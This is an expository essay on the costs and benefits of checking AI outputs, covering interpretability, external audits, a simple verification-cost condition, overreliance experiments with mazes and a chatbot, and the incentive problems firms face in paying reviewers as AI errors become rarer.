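# The costs and benefits of interpretability and audit in AI oversight

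## What does it mean to check an AI system, and when is checking worth its cost?

Oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is people's ability to learn what the system does and to correct or stop it. This is harder for present-day AI than for most machines because nobody wrote down how these systems work. Developers design a training process, and a neural network (a very large set of numerical parameters, or weights) learns its abilities from data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how such networks work internally, notes that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms that training produces, and almost never do.

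Anyone who wants to know whether to rely on an AI system has to check it, which takes time, money and expertise. These make up the verification cost. People often skip the check and act on an answer that nobody has examined. If the answer is wrong, accepting it counts as overreliance. Skipping the check may still have been sensible, depending on what it would probably have found, what it would have cost and who would have gained from it.

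### Three ways of checking

The most familiar way to check an AI system is to test whether a single output is right, as when a lawyer looks up a court case that a chatbot cited or a programmer runs the code it wrote. Anyone who knows the subject well enough can do this with ordinary user access. The cost varies widely. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the cost of verifying a task as the expert's wage, multiplied by the time the truth takes to come out and divided by the expert's experience. That time can range from milliseconds for a fault in code to years for a bad venture investment. Experience makes checking faster but not always cheaper, because the wages of the best experts can rise more quickly than their speed.

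We can learn little from a correct output about how the model arrived at it. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computation. Sharkey and colleagues trace work in the field to two questions: why a model made a particular decision, and how it solves a whole class of problems. The answers matter because a model can be right for bad reasons. Some image models learned to recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and someone who checked only the labels the models gave to fishing photographs would not have noticed the problem.

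Researchers who want to reverse-engineer a network break it into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder instead, a second network that splits the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Other researchers start with a concept, such as harmful intent, and build a probe, a small classifier that detects the concept from the model's internal activity. What the probe detects correlates with the concept but may not drive the model's behaviour. Both approaches require specialists and white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal activity as well as its inputs and outputs. The developer's staff have this access, as do outsiders whom the developer admits. If a model has open weights, meaning the developer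 has published its parameters, anyone with the skill and the computers can do the work.

An external audit examines the company as well as the model. An independent party checks the developer's claims, systems and practices against stated standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such audits for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. An audit will normally include evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, but a harmful failure can also start with poor information security or with a model that the company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff.

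Researchers disagree somewhat about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sets the minimum at black-box access, in which the auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs, because this yields concrete evidence about the actual system and anyone can repeat the queries. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more. White-box access lets an auditor mount stronger attacks and retrain the model to test its capabilities, while documents, data and internal test results help the auditor decide where to look. The two positions are compatible, since the first sets only a minimum. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by assurance level, meaning how much confidence their conclusions deserve given the access and assumptions behind them, and expect higher levels to cost more.

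### The checking condition

Whatever the method, a check is worth making when

e × d × L > c

where e is the chance of an error, d the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L the loss that finding it avoids, and c the cost of the check. Suppose that an AI system gets 2% of its answers wrong, that a check catches 80% of the errors, that each error does $1,000 of damage and that a check costs $5. Then the check is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $16, and it pays. Over a thousand answers there will be about 20 errors. Checking everything costs $5,000, catches 16 of them and saves $16,000. Four get through.

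In the 1980s, the statistician W. E. Deming gave manufacturers the same rule for incoming parts, assuming a perfect check (d = 1). Michel Baudin explains it in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), a post on his manufacturing blog. Under Deming's rule, manufacturers should inspect every part if the share of defectives exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. In the example above, where the check is imperfect, checking is worth its cost if the error rate exceeds 0.625%.

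L needs some care because a worker who finds an error may still fail to correct it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a more general form of the condition, in which the gain from catching an error is the amount at stake times the chance that the worker then gets the task right, minus the cost of redoing it. If a second attempt succeeds three times in four and costs $50 of work, catching the $1,000 error is worth $700, and the check is worth $11.20. The paper also treats checking as a matter of degree. A quick look finds the glaring mistakes, each further mistake takes more effort to find, and a sensible worker stops when more effort is no longer worth it.

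The example's 80% detection rate is also generous. Huang and colleagues apply their model to data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases, counting a case as a success if the reading matched expert opinion on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone succeeded in 44.7% of cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's output in 39.5%. From this they infer that the clinician caught and acted on only 9.3% of the AI's errors, while checking took 106.7 units of time, against 172.5 for reading a case unaided. I would not rely on the exact figure, because the clinician with the AI's output succeeded in only one more case than the AI alone, and Huang and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration. But at a detection rate that low, the $5 check in the example would be worth only $1.86.

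The condition also assumes that the result of the check would change what somebody does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) works this out for an AI agent that has to decide whether to rely on a stored note that may be false. If acting on a false note does little harm, the agent should act whatever the check finds. If it does so much harm that the agent would hold back even after a passed check, the result doesn't matter either. The check is a waste of money in both cases. It is worth paying for only between these extremes, and only if it is cheap enough. In the running example, if the check never raises a false alarm, an answer that passes still has about a 0.4% chance of being wrong, which is an expected loss of about $4. A user who would lose only $3 by doing without the answer should do without it.

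AI models do not reliably judge when a check is worth its cost. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave language models scenarios in which they could pay to test an imperfect partner before relying on it. Testing was the better choice in 42 scenarios and skipping the test was better in 32. In one scenario where skipping was better, the test cost 0.30 and lowered the expected later loss by only 0.046, yet six of seven models bought it.

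### When the person who checks is not the person who loses

Suppose that the user in the example bears only $200 of the $1,000 loss, and the rest falls on a customer or a patient. The check is still worth $16 to everyone combined, but it is worth only 0.02 × 0.8 × $200 = $3.20 to the user, and it still costs $5. Even a careful, perfectly informed user would therefore skip it. The check would be worth its cost to the user only if their share of the loss rose above $312.50.

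Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides an externality. Here each skipped check saves the user $1.80 on balance and leaves everybody together $11 worse off. The same gap can open inside an organisation. In the main numerical example that Huang and colleagues use, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, while the institution feels only 0.3 of the worker's effort. The worker will then stop checking well before the institution would like. (Liability and market competition can narrow this gap or widen it.)

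### What the formula leaves out

In practice, the user doesn't know the error rate e. Baudin uses Laplace's rule of succession to show that a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who started with no idea of the error rate and has since seen n correct items in a row should put the chance that the next one is wrong at 1/(n + 2). In the running example, a user who bears $200 of the loss therefore has reason to stop checking after about 30 correct answers. When everyone's losses are counted, checking is worth its cost until about 158. Both figures hold only if the system stays the same. Papadakis, in a 1985 article, stresses that Deming's criterion presupposes continuous monitoring, so that no batch from a process that has gone wrong reaches the inspector. A user has no such guarantee when an AI provider replaces the model overnight.

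The value of e also varies from answer to answer. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies systems that first give each answer a quick automatic score and then accept it, reject it or run a stronger check, whichever has the lowest expected cost. That calculation includes the cost of rejecting good answers, which e × d × L ignores. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) examines a different problem, the length of a report. If a report makes 100 claims, one of them false, a reader who checks ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it. With another 100 true claims, the chance drops to 5%. The longer report may look better supported, but the reader learns less about it from the same ten checks.

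The value of checking also depends on whether errors are correlated. Two independent checks that each catch 80% of errors will together catch 96%, so in the example an automatic second check is worth $3.20 per answer, more than its $1 cost. If it misses exactly what the first one missed, it is worth nothing. Catalini and colleagues object to having AI verify AI for this reason. The checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks, making the user more confident without making the answers more accurate. When thousands of firms rely on one model, a single flaw can also affect them all in the same week, and a calculation that considers one answer at a time leaves out that risk.

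The other omissions mostly make checking look less valuable than it is. A check's findings can improve later decisions, so a test that loses money on the first answer may save money over a hundred answers. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* includes scenarios where skipping the test saves money at once but costs more later. The prospect of a check can also change behaviour. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect independent review may invest earlier in safeguards. The formula is misleading if it is applied without accounting for this deterrence. Suppose the prospect of inspection lowers a supplier's error rate from 2% to 0.5%. Each check is now worth only $4, less than it costs, so the buyer cancels the inspections, and the supplier then has no reason to keep the error rate low.

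### Costs per use and fixed costs

The cost of checking outputs one at a time grows with use. The thousandth contract takes about as long to read as the first, and reading one contract usually reveals little about the next. With interpretability and audit, most of the expense comes once, before anybody benefits, and the finding can then serve every user of the same model. A probe has both kinds of cost, since researchers pay to build it and then pay a comparatively small amount to run it on each answer.

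In a hypothetical case, a study costs $1 million and lets the developer remove a fault that spoils one answer in a thousand. Each spoiled answer costs the user $1,000, so the study is worth $1 per answer and pays for itself after a million answers, which is not many for a popular model. But a firm that uses 10,000 answers a year gains only $10,000 a year and would never commission the study. Five hundred such firms would together gain $5 million a year, but each does best if another firm pays. For this reason, Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat verification infrastructure as a public good, meaning something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Brundage and colleagues note that buyers share the benefit of an audit in the same way, because one credible audit can spare many companies and agencies from trying to evaluate a frontier system on their own.

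The saving lasts only while the finding holds. Developers change their models, the surrounding software and the safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. For the study above, a million should be compared with the number of answers the model gives before somebody changes it in a way that matters.

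## Why do people accept AI outputs they have not checked?

There are two main explanations. One is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. If that is the cause, people will accept wrong answers even when checking is easy and mistakes are serious. The other is that checking takes effort, and people skip it when they expect the time and effort to outweigh the losses they would avoid themselves.

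The two explanations, bias and the effort of checking, often predict the same behaviour. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which workers relied more on AI advice when tasks were harder, even where the AI was less accurate. The workers may have trusted the AI too much, but harder tasks also take longer to check. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to make checking easier, or raise the reward for a right answer, while keeping the AI's accuracy the same. If people then accept fewer wrong answers, effort matters. If they still accept them when checking takes almost no effort and a mistake costs them money, bias is the better explanation.

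Even this test is imperfect. People can respond to incentives and still check too little, and those who accept a wrong answer may be unable to see that it is wrong, however hard they try.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied effort and reward in five studies with 731 online participants. Each participant had to find which of four exits a maze led to, while a simulated AI suggested an answer. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies, so copying it offered no real gain in accuracy. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. (Someone guessing at random would agree with a wrong suggestion a quarter of the time.)

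The first study, with 340 participants, used mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Half the participants saw only the AI's suggestion. The others also saw a highlighted path to the exit, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Among people who saw only the suggestion, overreliance was much higher in the medium mazes than in the easy ones, although the AI was equally accurate in both. The difference in the statistical model was 3.97, with a 95% credible interval from 2.53 to 5.48. (These figures are model coefficients and not percentages, so they are useful mainly for comparing effects.)

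The highlighted path made no detectable difference in the easy mazes, where people could find the exit almost as quickly without it. In the hard mazes, it reduced overreliance by 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76). Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes, but the estimate of 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) was too uncertain to confirm it.

The second study made the AI's explanation much harder to follow without changing the information in it. The researchers gave 170 new participants the AI's path in words ("left, up, right, up") and compared them with the participants who had seen it highlighted. Overreliance was 1.63 higher with the written path in both the medium and the hard mazes. Compared with no explanation, the written path neither reduced nor increased overreliance. The lack of an increase counts against the idea that people find any explanation reassuring, whether or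 not they read it.

In a third, exploratory study, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the AI's errors easier to notice. Sixteen people saw a path that stopped where it hit a wall, and fifteen saw one that turned blue after crossing the wall. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was small, and an AI that could mark its own mistakes would have little need for a human checker. Still, the result counts against a strong form of automation bias, which would have led at least some of these people to accept a visibly wrong answer.

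In the fourth study, each of the 114 participants solved hard mazes, earning 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. Overreliance was 0.93 lower (0.41 to 1.46) at the higher rate, while the highlighted path lowered it by 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36). Making the check easier seems to have reduced overreliance more than raising the pay fiftyfold, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates come from separate models.

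The last study measured how much 76 people valued the AI's explanations. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with the explanation as well for fewer credits, and the researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice. People gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. These sums are tiny, since 100 credits were worth 10 cents in a medium maze, but the preferences match the behaviour in the other studies.

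The studies are good evidence that effort and reward affect overreliance. They don't show that people consciously weigh up each check, and Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the weighing as subconscious. The conditions were also unusually favorable for checking, with low stakes, one right answer to each task, and AI explanations that exposed every error the AI made.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

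Most explanations of AI outputs do not help people check them. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this is why explanations rarely improve decisions. In their view, an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and whether it faithfully describes the AI's reasoning is largely irrelevant.

Fok and Weld also use a maze as an example. Suppose an AI says only whether there is a way through. Without an explanation, the user can either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI shows a path, the user can trace it in a few seconds. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science in which finding a solution may take exponential time but checking one is quick, such as colouring a network with three colours so that no two connected points share one. If the AI's path crosses a wall, though, the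 user still doesn't know whether the maze can be solved, because there may be another way through.

An AI that judges whether a hotel review is fake might highlight the words that influenced it most. The highlights may accurately show what the model did, but the reader still has no way to find out whether the review is fake. If the words look suspicious, the reader will feel reassured that the AI is right, and if they don't, the reader can easily think of a reason why it might be right anyway. Highlighting works much better for a factual question when the AI highlights the sentence in a trusted source that contains the answer.

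Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. The standard is demanding because the person and the AI together must do better than either does alone. In 24 cases, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. Twenty-one of these did not meet the standard, and in the other three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. In the remaining five cases, which include the maze studies, people could use the explanation to verify the answer, and all five met the standard.

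The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, when the results were already public. They also say that verifiability is a matter of degree, which a table of ticks and crosses doesn't show. Still, the basic point is hard to dispute, and it explains why an explanation can leave overreliance unchanged or make it worse. An explanation doesn't make checking easier if reading it takes as long as doing the task, or if it doesn't help the user judge whether the answer is right.

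Fok and Weld limit their claim to decisions about individual cases. They accept that explanations of a model's reasoning may help developers debug the model or predict how it will behave on new problems.

### What a worker with no bias would do

The maze studies show that people respond to costs, but not how much unchecked use costs alone could produce. Huang and colleagues work this out for an unbiased worker who knows how often the AI succeeds. The worker picks whichever option has the greatest net benefit: doing the task by hand, giving it to the AI without checking the result, or giving it to the AI and checking.

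In their main numerical example, the worker succeeds in 75% of tasks and the AI in 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and failure costs 6. For the institution the figures are 14 and 12. The AI costs nothing to use, while a task done by hand costs the worker 5 × (1 − β) in effort, where β is the worker's execution efficiency. Take a worker with β = 0.5, for whom doing a task by hand costs 2.5. The worker's payoffs are

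by hand: 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0

AI, unchecked: 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1

So the worker gains 1.1 by handing the task to the AI, even though the AI does it worse. The institution, which bears only 0.3 of the worker's effort, loses 1.85, falling from 6.75 to 4.9.

Huang and colleagues assume that a worker who checks the AI's answers with effort s, between 0 and 1, finds a share 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of its errors, where α is the worker's verification reliability. They also assume that this effort lowers the worker's payoff by s. A worker with α = 0.5 who makes a full effort finds half the errors, and one with α = 1 finds two thirds.

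The AI fails 35% of the time. Catching a failure is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 to the worker, after subtracting the work of redoing the task. The first bit of effort finds errors at a rate of 2α, so its expected benefit is 0.35 × 8 × 2α = 5.6α per unit. Checking is worthwhile only if this benefit exceeds the burden of the effort, which is 1 per unit, so α must be above about 0.18. Below that, the worker does best by not checking at all.

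| What the worker does (β = 0.5) | Tasks that succeed | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Uses the AI, no checking (α below 0.18) | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Uses the AI and checks, α = 0.25 | 69% | 3.17 | 5.81 |
| Uses the AI and checks, α = 0.5 | 76% | 3.55 | 7.34 |

The institution does better than it did before the AI arrived only if α is above about 0.37. Between 0.18 and 0.37, the worker does check, and a manager who looked in would see this, but too many errors still get through. At α = 0.25, checking finds only 15% of the errors.

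Small differences in skill can also have large effects on behaviour. With β = 0.5, checking effort rises from zero at α = 0.18 to 0.37 at α = 0.25, which is more than half the maximum that any worker with this efficiency would choose. Among more efficient workers, the change is a sudden jump. With β = 0.8, a worker with α = 0.35 does every task by hand, while one with α = 0.36 gives every task to the AI and checks with an effort of 0.76. The institution gets about 0.15 less per task from the second worker, even though that worker is slightly better at checking.

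A more accurate AI can also leave the institution worse off. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, and a worker with β = 0.8 is a poor checker (α = 0.1). Before the improvement, this worker did everything by hand, which was worth 7.2 to the institution. Afterward, the worker's best option is to hand everything to the AI unchecked, and the institution gets only 6.2. The loss disappears once the AI succeeds about 74% of the time, nearly as often as the worker.

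Experimental evidence that better AI can reduce people's effort predates this model. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had professional recruiters assess job applications with help from AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort. That need not be a mistake, since each check is worth less when the AI makes fewer errors.

Huang and colleagues chose their numbers to make these effects visible, so they are not estimates of any real workplace. The sudden switches become gradual if handing over a larger share of the work becomes steadily more awkward for the worker. Even so, a good deal of overreliance can arise in the model without any bias, and bias would add to it. If the worker who checks efficiently but unreliably believes that the AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true figure is still 65%, that worker hands everything over and the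 institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 4.9. The worker's own payoff also falls, by 0.4. That loss is one way to recognise bias, since a worker with accurate beliefs would never choose it.

### What remains when people have reason to be right

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that some people go beyond saving effort and adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition or deliberation. They call this cognitive surrender. They distinguish it from offloading, as when someone uses a calculator for one step but stays in charge of the reasoning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human-like, makes the same distinction, with surrender beginning when the output replaces the user's judgement instead of supporting it.

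Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

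The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 participants. Those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was programmed to be correct and 31.5% when it was programmed to be wrong. Participants with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and they followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time when they consulted it.

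The last figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. Participants working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the chatbot affected only the people who opened it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one roughly 27% of the times they opened it.

The fall also doesn't show that relying on the chatbot was a bad choice. Averaged over its right and wrong answers, people with the chatbot got about 51% right, which is better than 45.8%. Someone who copied it every time would have got about half the questions right with almost no thought. Nobody told the participants that it would be wrong so often, and those who had used chatbots before may have had good reason to expect better.

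The third experiment is more informative about bias because it gave some participants a reason to be right and a way to notice errors. Of 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. The other 212 got neither the bonus nor the feedback. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer, the first group rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the second group. Incentives and feedback together more than doubled the rejection rate, but the participants who had them still followed the wrong answer more than half the time.

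People with the bonus and feedback were right 64.2% of the time on the one question they had to answer without the chatbot, but only 45.5% of the time on questions where the chatbot was wrong. This gap is the best evidence in the three experiments that some bias remains when incentives improve. Many of these people could evidently have solved the problem. They had a reason to do so and had begun to learn from the feedback that the chatbot made mistakes.

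Shaw and Nave's experiment is still not conclusive. The 20-cent bonus was small, and each participant met only about three wrong answers, which left little time to learn. The same group scored 81.0% when the chatbot was right, so its help and harm nearly cancelled out: accuracy was 63.3% with the chatbot and 64.2% without it. A person who wanted to save effort could have knowingly accepted that trade-off. Shaw and Nave also introduced the bonus and the feedback together, so the effect of money alone is unknown. The 50-cent maze study better isolates the effect of pay, and there too overreliance fell but did not disappear.

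Shaw and Nave's second experiment fits the effort explanation less well. They gave some of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. These participants consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9% without a time limit, and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% compared with 74.6%). If people use the chatbot to save effort, one would expect them to rely on it more under time pressure, which makes thinking harder. Typing a question into a chatbot also takes time, which may explain part of why they didn't.

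### Confidence, trust and what people actually do

People's reports of their own confidence are in some ways harder than their behaviour to reconcile with the idea that they are deliberately saving effort. A person who knowingly skips a check ought to feel less sure of the answer. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, and people without it at 65.3. If we read the ratings as estimates of their own scores, the first group was about 26 points too confident and the second about 20. Confidence did not fall reliably among people who had received more wrong answers.

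In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every question. They were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. A rating 10 points higher went with 22% better odds of being right, but people's confidence gave them little warning that the chatbot had misled them. For oversight, this matters more than whether they were lazy. Someone who knows that an answer is unchecked can tell a colleague or come back to it later, but is unlikely to do either if they feel sure of it.

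Self-reported trust is harder to interpret. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a trust questionnaire had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. But Shaw and Nave gave them the questionnaire after the task, so people may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* gives a similar caution about a study in which people who attributed knowledge or intelligence to an AI also relied on it more. The study did not establish that the attribution caused the reliance.

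Reasoning ability also seems to matter, though less consistently. In the first experiment, people who did better on a short reasoning test were much less likely to follow wrong answers, as one would expect if checking is easier for them. In the second, scores on the test made no detectable difference.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which designs help them. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on designs that force users to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. These designs reduced overreliance, but they also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose a design by asking its users which they preferred would therefore tend to pick one that helped them less.

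Skipping checks may also make later checks harder. Shaw and Nave cite an endoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in which physicians who had repeatedly deferred to an AI became worse at diagnosis without it. Huang and colleagues treat a worker's ability to find errors as fixed, but if it depends on the skills needed to work without AI, it will decline with disuse. In their example, a worker with β = 0.5 whose reliability fell from 0.25 to 0.17 would go from checking a little to not checking at all, which would be the right choice by the worker's own reckoning.

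## Why do organisations let unchecked outputs through?

An employer can pay people to check AI outputs, but as the AI improves and errors become rarer, the employer must pay reviewers more to keep looking for them. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

### Paying people to find rare errors

In a simplified version of the paradox, a reviewer approves AI outputs and the firm cannot see how carefully. It learns later whether each approved output was right, and pays a bonus b if it was. A check costs the reviewer c in time and effort and always finds the error if there is one. When the AI is right, the reviewer earns the bonus with or without checking. The check matters only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability e, so it raises the expected bonus by e × b. The reviewer will check only if

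e × b ≥ c, which means b ≥ c/e.

If a check costs the reviewer $2 of effort, the bonus for a right answer must be at least $40 to make checking worthwhile when the AI gets 5% of outputs wrong, and at least $400 when it gets 0.5% wrong. A reviewer who checks always ends up with a right answer, so the firm pays the bonus on every output, which at the lower error rate means paying at least $400 for $2 of effort.

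Suppose that each error that gets through costs the firm $1,000.

| AI's error rate | Expected loss per output if nobody checks | Bonus needed per output | Firm's cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 | $20 | Pay for checking |
| 5% | $50 | $40 | Pay for checking |
| 4% | $40 | $50 | Let outputs through |
| 0.5% | $5 | $400 | Let outputs through |

Checking is worth the $2 of effort until the error rate falls to 0.2%. But the firm stops checking at about 4.5%, where the bonus c/e rises above the expected loss e × L. Between those two rates, it lets outputs through even though checking them would be worth the effort.

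A slightly better AI can also cost the firm more. At a 4.5% error rate the bonus is about $44, compared with $40 at 5%, and the firm gains only once the rate falls below 4%. The example ignores the cost of correcting errors, so it would make a very bad AI look better than it is. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, a firm may delay adopting better AI, prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures.

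*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that the problem extends beyond this bonus. If pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers, the expected payment needed to sustain any given effort grows at least as fast as 1/e. Random spot checks don't lower the expected payment, because a firm that inspects one output in ten and pays only for those must offer ten times the bonus.

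More elaborate rules, such as a prize for a perfect batch, still require payments that grow without limit as errors disappear, but the lower bound that Yin and colleagues prove for these rules is much weaker. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, it grows with the logarithm of 1/e, where e is the error rate. A fall in errors from 5% to 0.5% raises this minimum by about 77%, while the simple bonus rises tenfold. The result leaves open the possibility that the paradox is mild at the error rates firms face today, but it doesn't show that any scheme can work with payments this low.

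The paradox also depends on the firm being unable to fine the reviewer. If the firm could fine the reviewer $400 for each missed error, it could pay $2 per output and the reviewer would still check. Yin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that pay is never negative, which is realistic for most employees. Few people would accept a job in which one missed error wiped out the pay for 200 checks, especially if even a careful check can miss errors. Professionals such as lawyers are a partial exception, since they can lose a licence or a reputation worth far more than the fee for one job.

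The other assumptions hold less strictly. Reviewers may take pride in their work, though Knowledge at Wharton warns managers that professional norms won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. Firms can observe some effort directly, for example by logging whether the reviewer opened the source document, but the log doesn't show whether the reviewer read it. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that people reduced their effort when they saw confident AI predictions, and that the best policy was to let the AI decide those cases alone.

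### Planted errors and other remedies

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors as a remedy. The firm deliberately corrupts a small share ρ of the outputs, keeps the right answers, and pays the reviewer a bonus b for each planted error they correct. The reviewer can't tell which outputs the firm has corrupted, so checking any output earns an expected bonus of ρ × b. If the firm corrupts 5% of outputs and the bonus is $40, checking earns $2 per output on average, just enough to cover the effort. The reviewer's incentive to check no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. In the example with 0.5% errors, the firm now pays about $2 to avoid an expected loss of $5.

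Planting errors to test reviewers works only if the errors look like the AI's own. Otherwise reviewers will learn to spot the planted errors and approve everything else unchecked. A firm can reuse past mistakes that have already been corrected, which look natural but are in limited supply. It also has to make sure that no planted error reaches a customer.

Although audited samples run into the paradox when used as an incentive, a firm can also use them to estimate the error rate and decide whether it needs to check at all. This evidence is expensive to collect. According to *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a firm needs 352 audited drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that no more than 0.85% of drafts contain one. It would need a new sample for each kind of task, and presumably after each major change to the model.

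A firm can also run a cheap, rough test first and pay for a detailed inspection only if the result leaves doubt. If the rough test costs 20 cents and sends one output in ten to a $5 inspection, the average cost is 70 cents per output. A firm can write the same arrangement into a contract with an AI supplier whose pay depends on quality. The saving depends on the rough test flagging the outputs that need a closer look.

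None of this ensures that reviewers stay good at finding errors. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models skill as something that grows when people work through the AI's failures and erodes when they lean on the machine. To keep their skill, people must handle at least this share of the work actively:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning from failures and γ the speed of erosion. If γ is a tenth of φ, the share is 67% when the AI fails 5% of the time and 95% when it fails 0.5% of the time. For radiology, *The Institutional Window* puts the share at more than nine cases in ten. A hospital that followed this rule would give up most of the time the AI could save.

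### More output than anyone can review

AI also increases the amount of material to check, so the number of errors can rise even when the error rate falls. A firm that produces 1,000 documents a week with errors in 4% of them has 40 faulty documents. If it triples its output and halves its error rate, it has 60.

When a firm expands its use of AI, the number of faulty documents that get past review can rise much faster than the number the AI produces. Suppose the firm's reviewers can check 1,000 documents a week and catch 80% of the faulty ones. At first the AI produces 1,000 documents a week, of which 40 are faulty. The reviewers check them all and miss eight. After the expansion, a more accurate AI produces 3,000 documents a week, of which 60 are faulty. The reviewers can check only a third of these, which contain 20 of the faulty documents, and they catch 16. The other 44 get through,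 more than five times as many as before, although the AI's error rate has halved.

Better AI may not reduce the errors that reach customers, even when reviewers have enough time to check everything. Lijo models a conscientious worker who takes an average of 5 minutes to find an error and 10 to repair it, and who counts all 600 minutes that a missed error wastes, whoever loses them. The worker stops searching when the chance that an undetected error remains falls to 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the worker spends 11.5 fewer minutes checking each draft, but 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. That share shrinks only if the AI's own error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point the worker stops checking. If the firm uses the saved time to produce three times as many drafts, three times as many errors reach its customers.

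The result depends on assumptions about how people search. When Lijo lets the worker stop at the first error found, escapes vary slightly with the AI's error rate. But managers who measure only working time are likely to miss the problem in either case, because a worker who skips the check looks more productive. In Lijo's example, two analysts receive the same AI draft. One corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other likes the draft and finishes in six.

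Organisations can face strong pressure to skip checks because reviewing AI outputs takes up much of the time that AI saves. When OpenAI announced GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, it said that AI models could do the work roughly 100 times faster than experts. The GDPval paper puts the speedup for GPT-5 at between 1.12 and 1.39 times once an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if GPT-5 never made a mistake. GPT-5 is now an old model, but a better one would face the same limit because it depends on how fast the reviewers work. To get a larger speedup, a firm has to review faster or review less.

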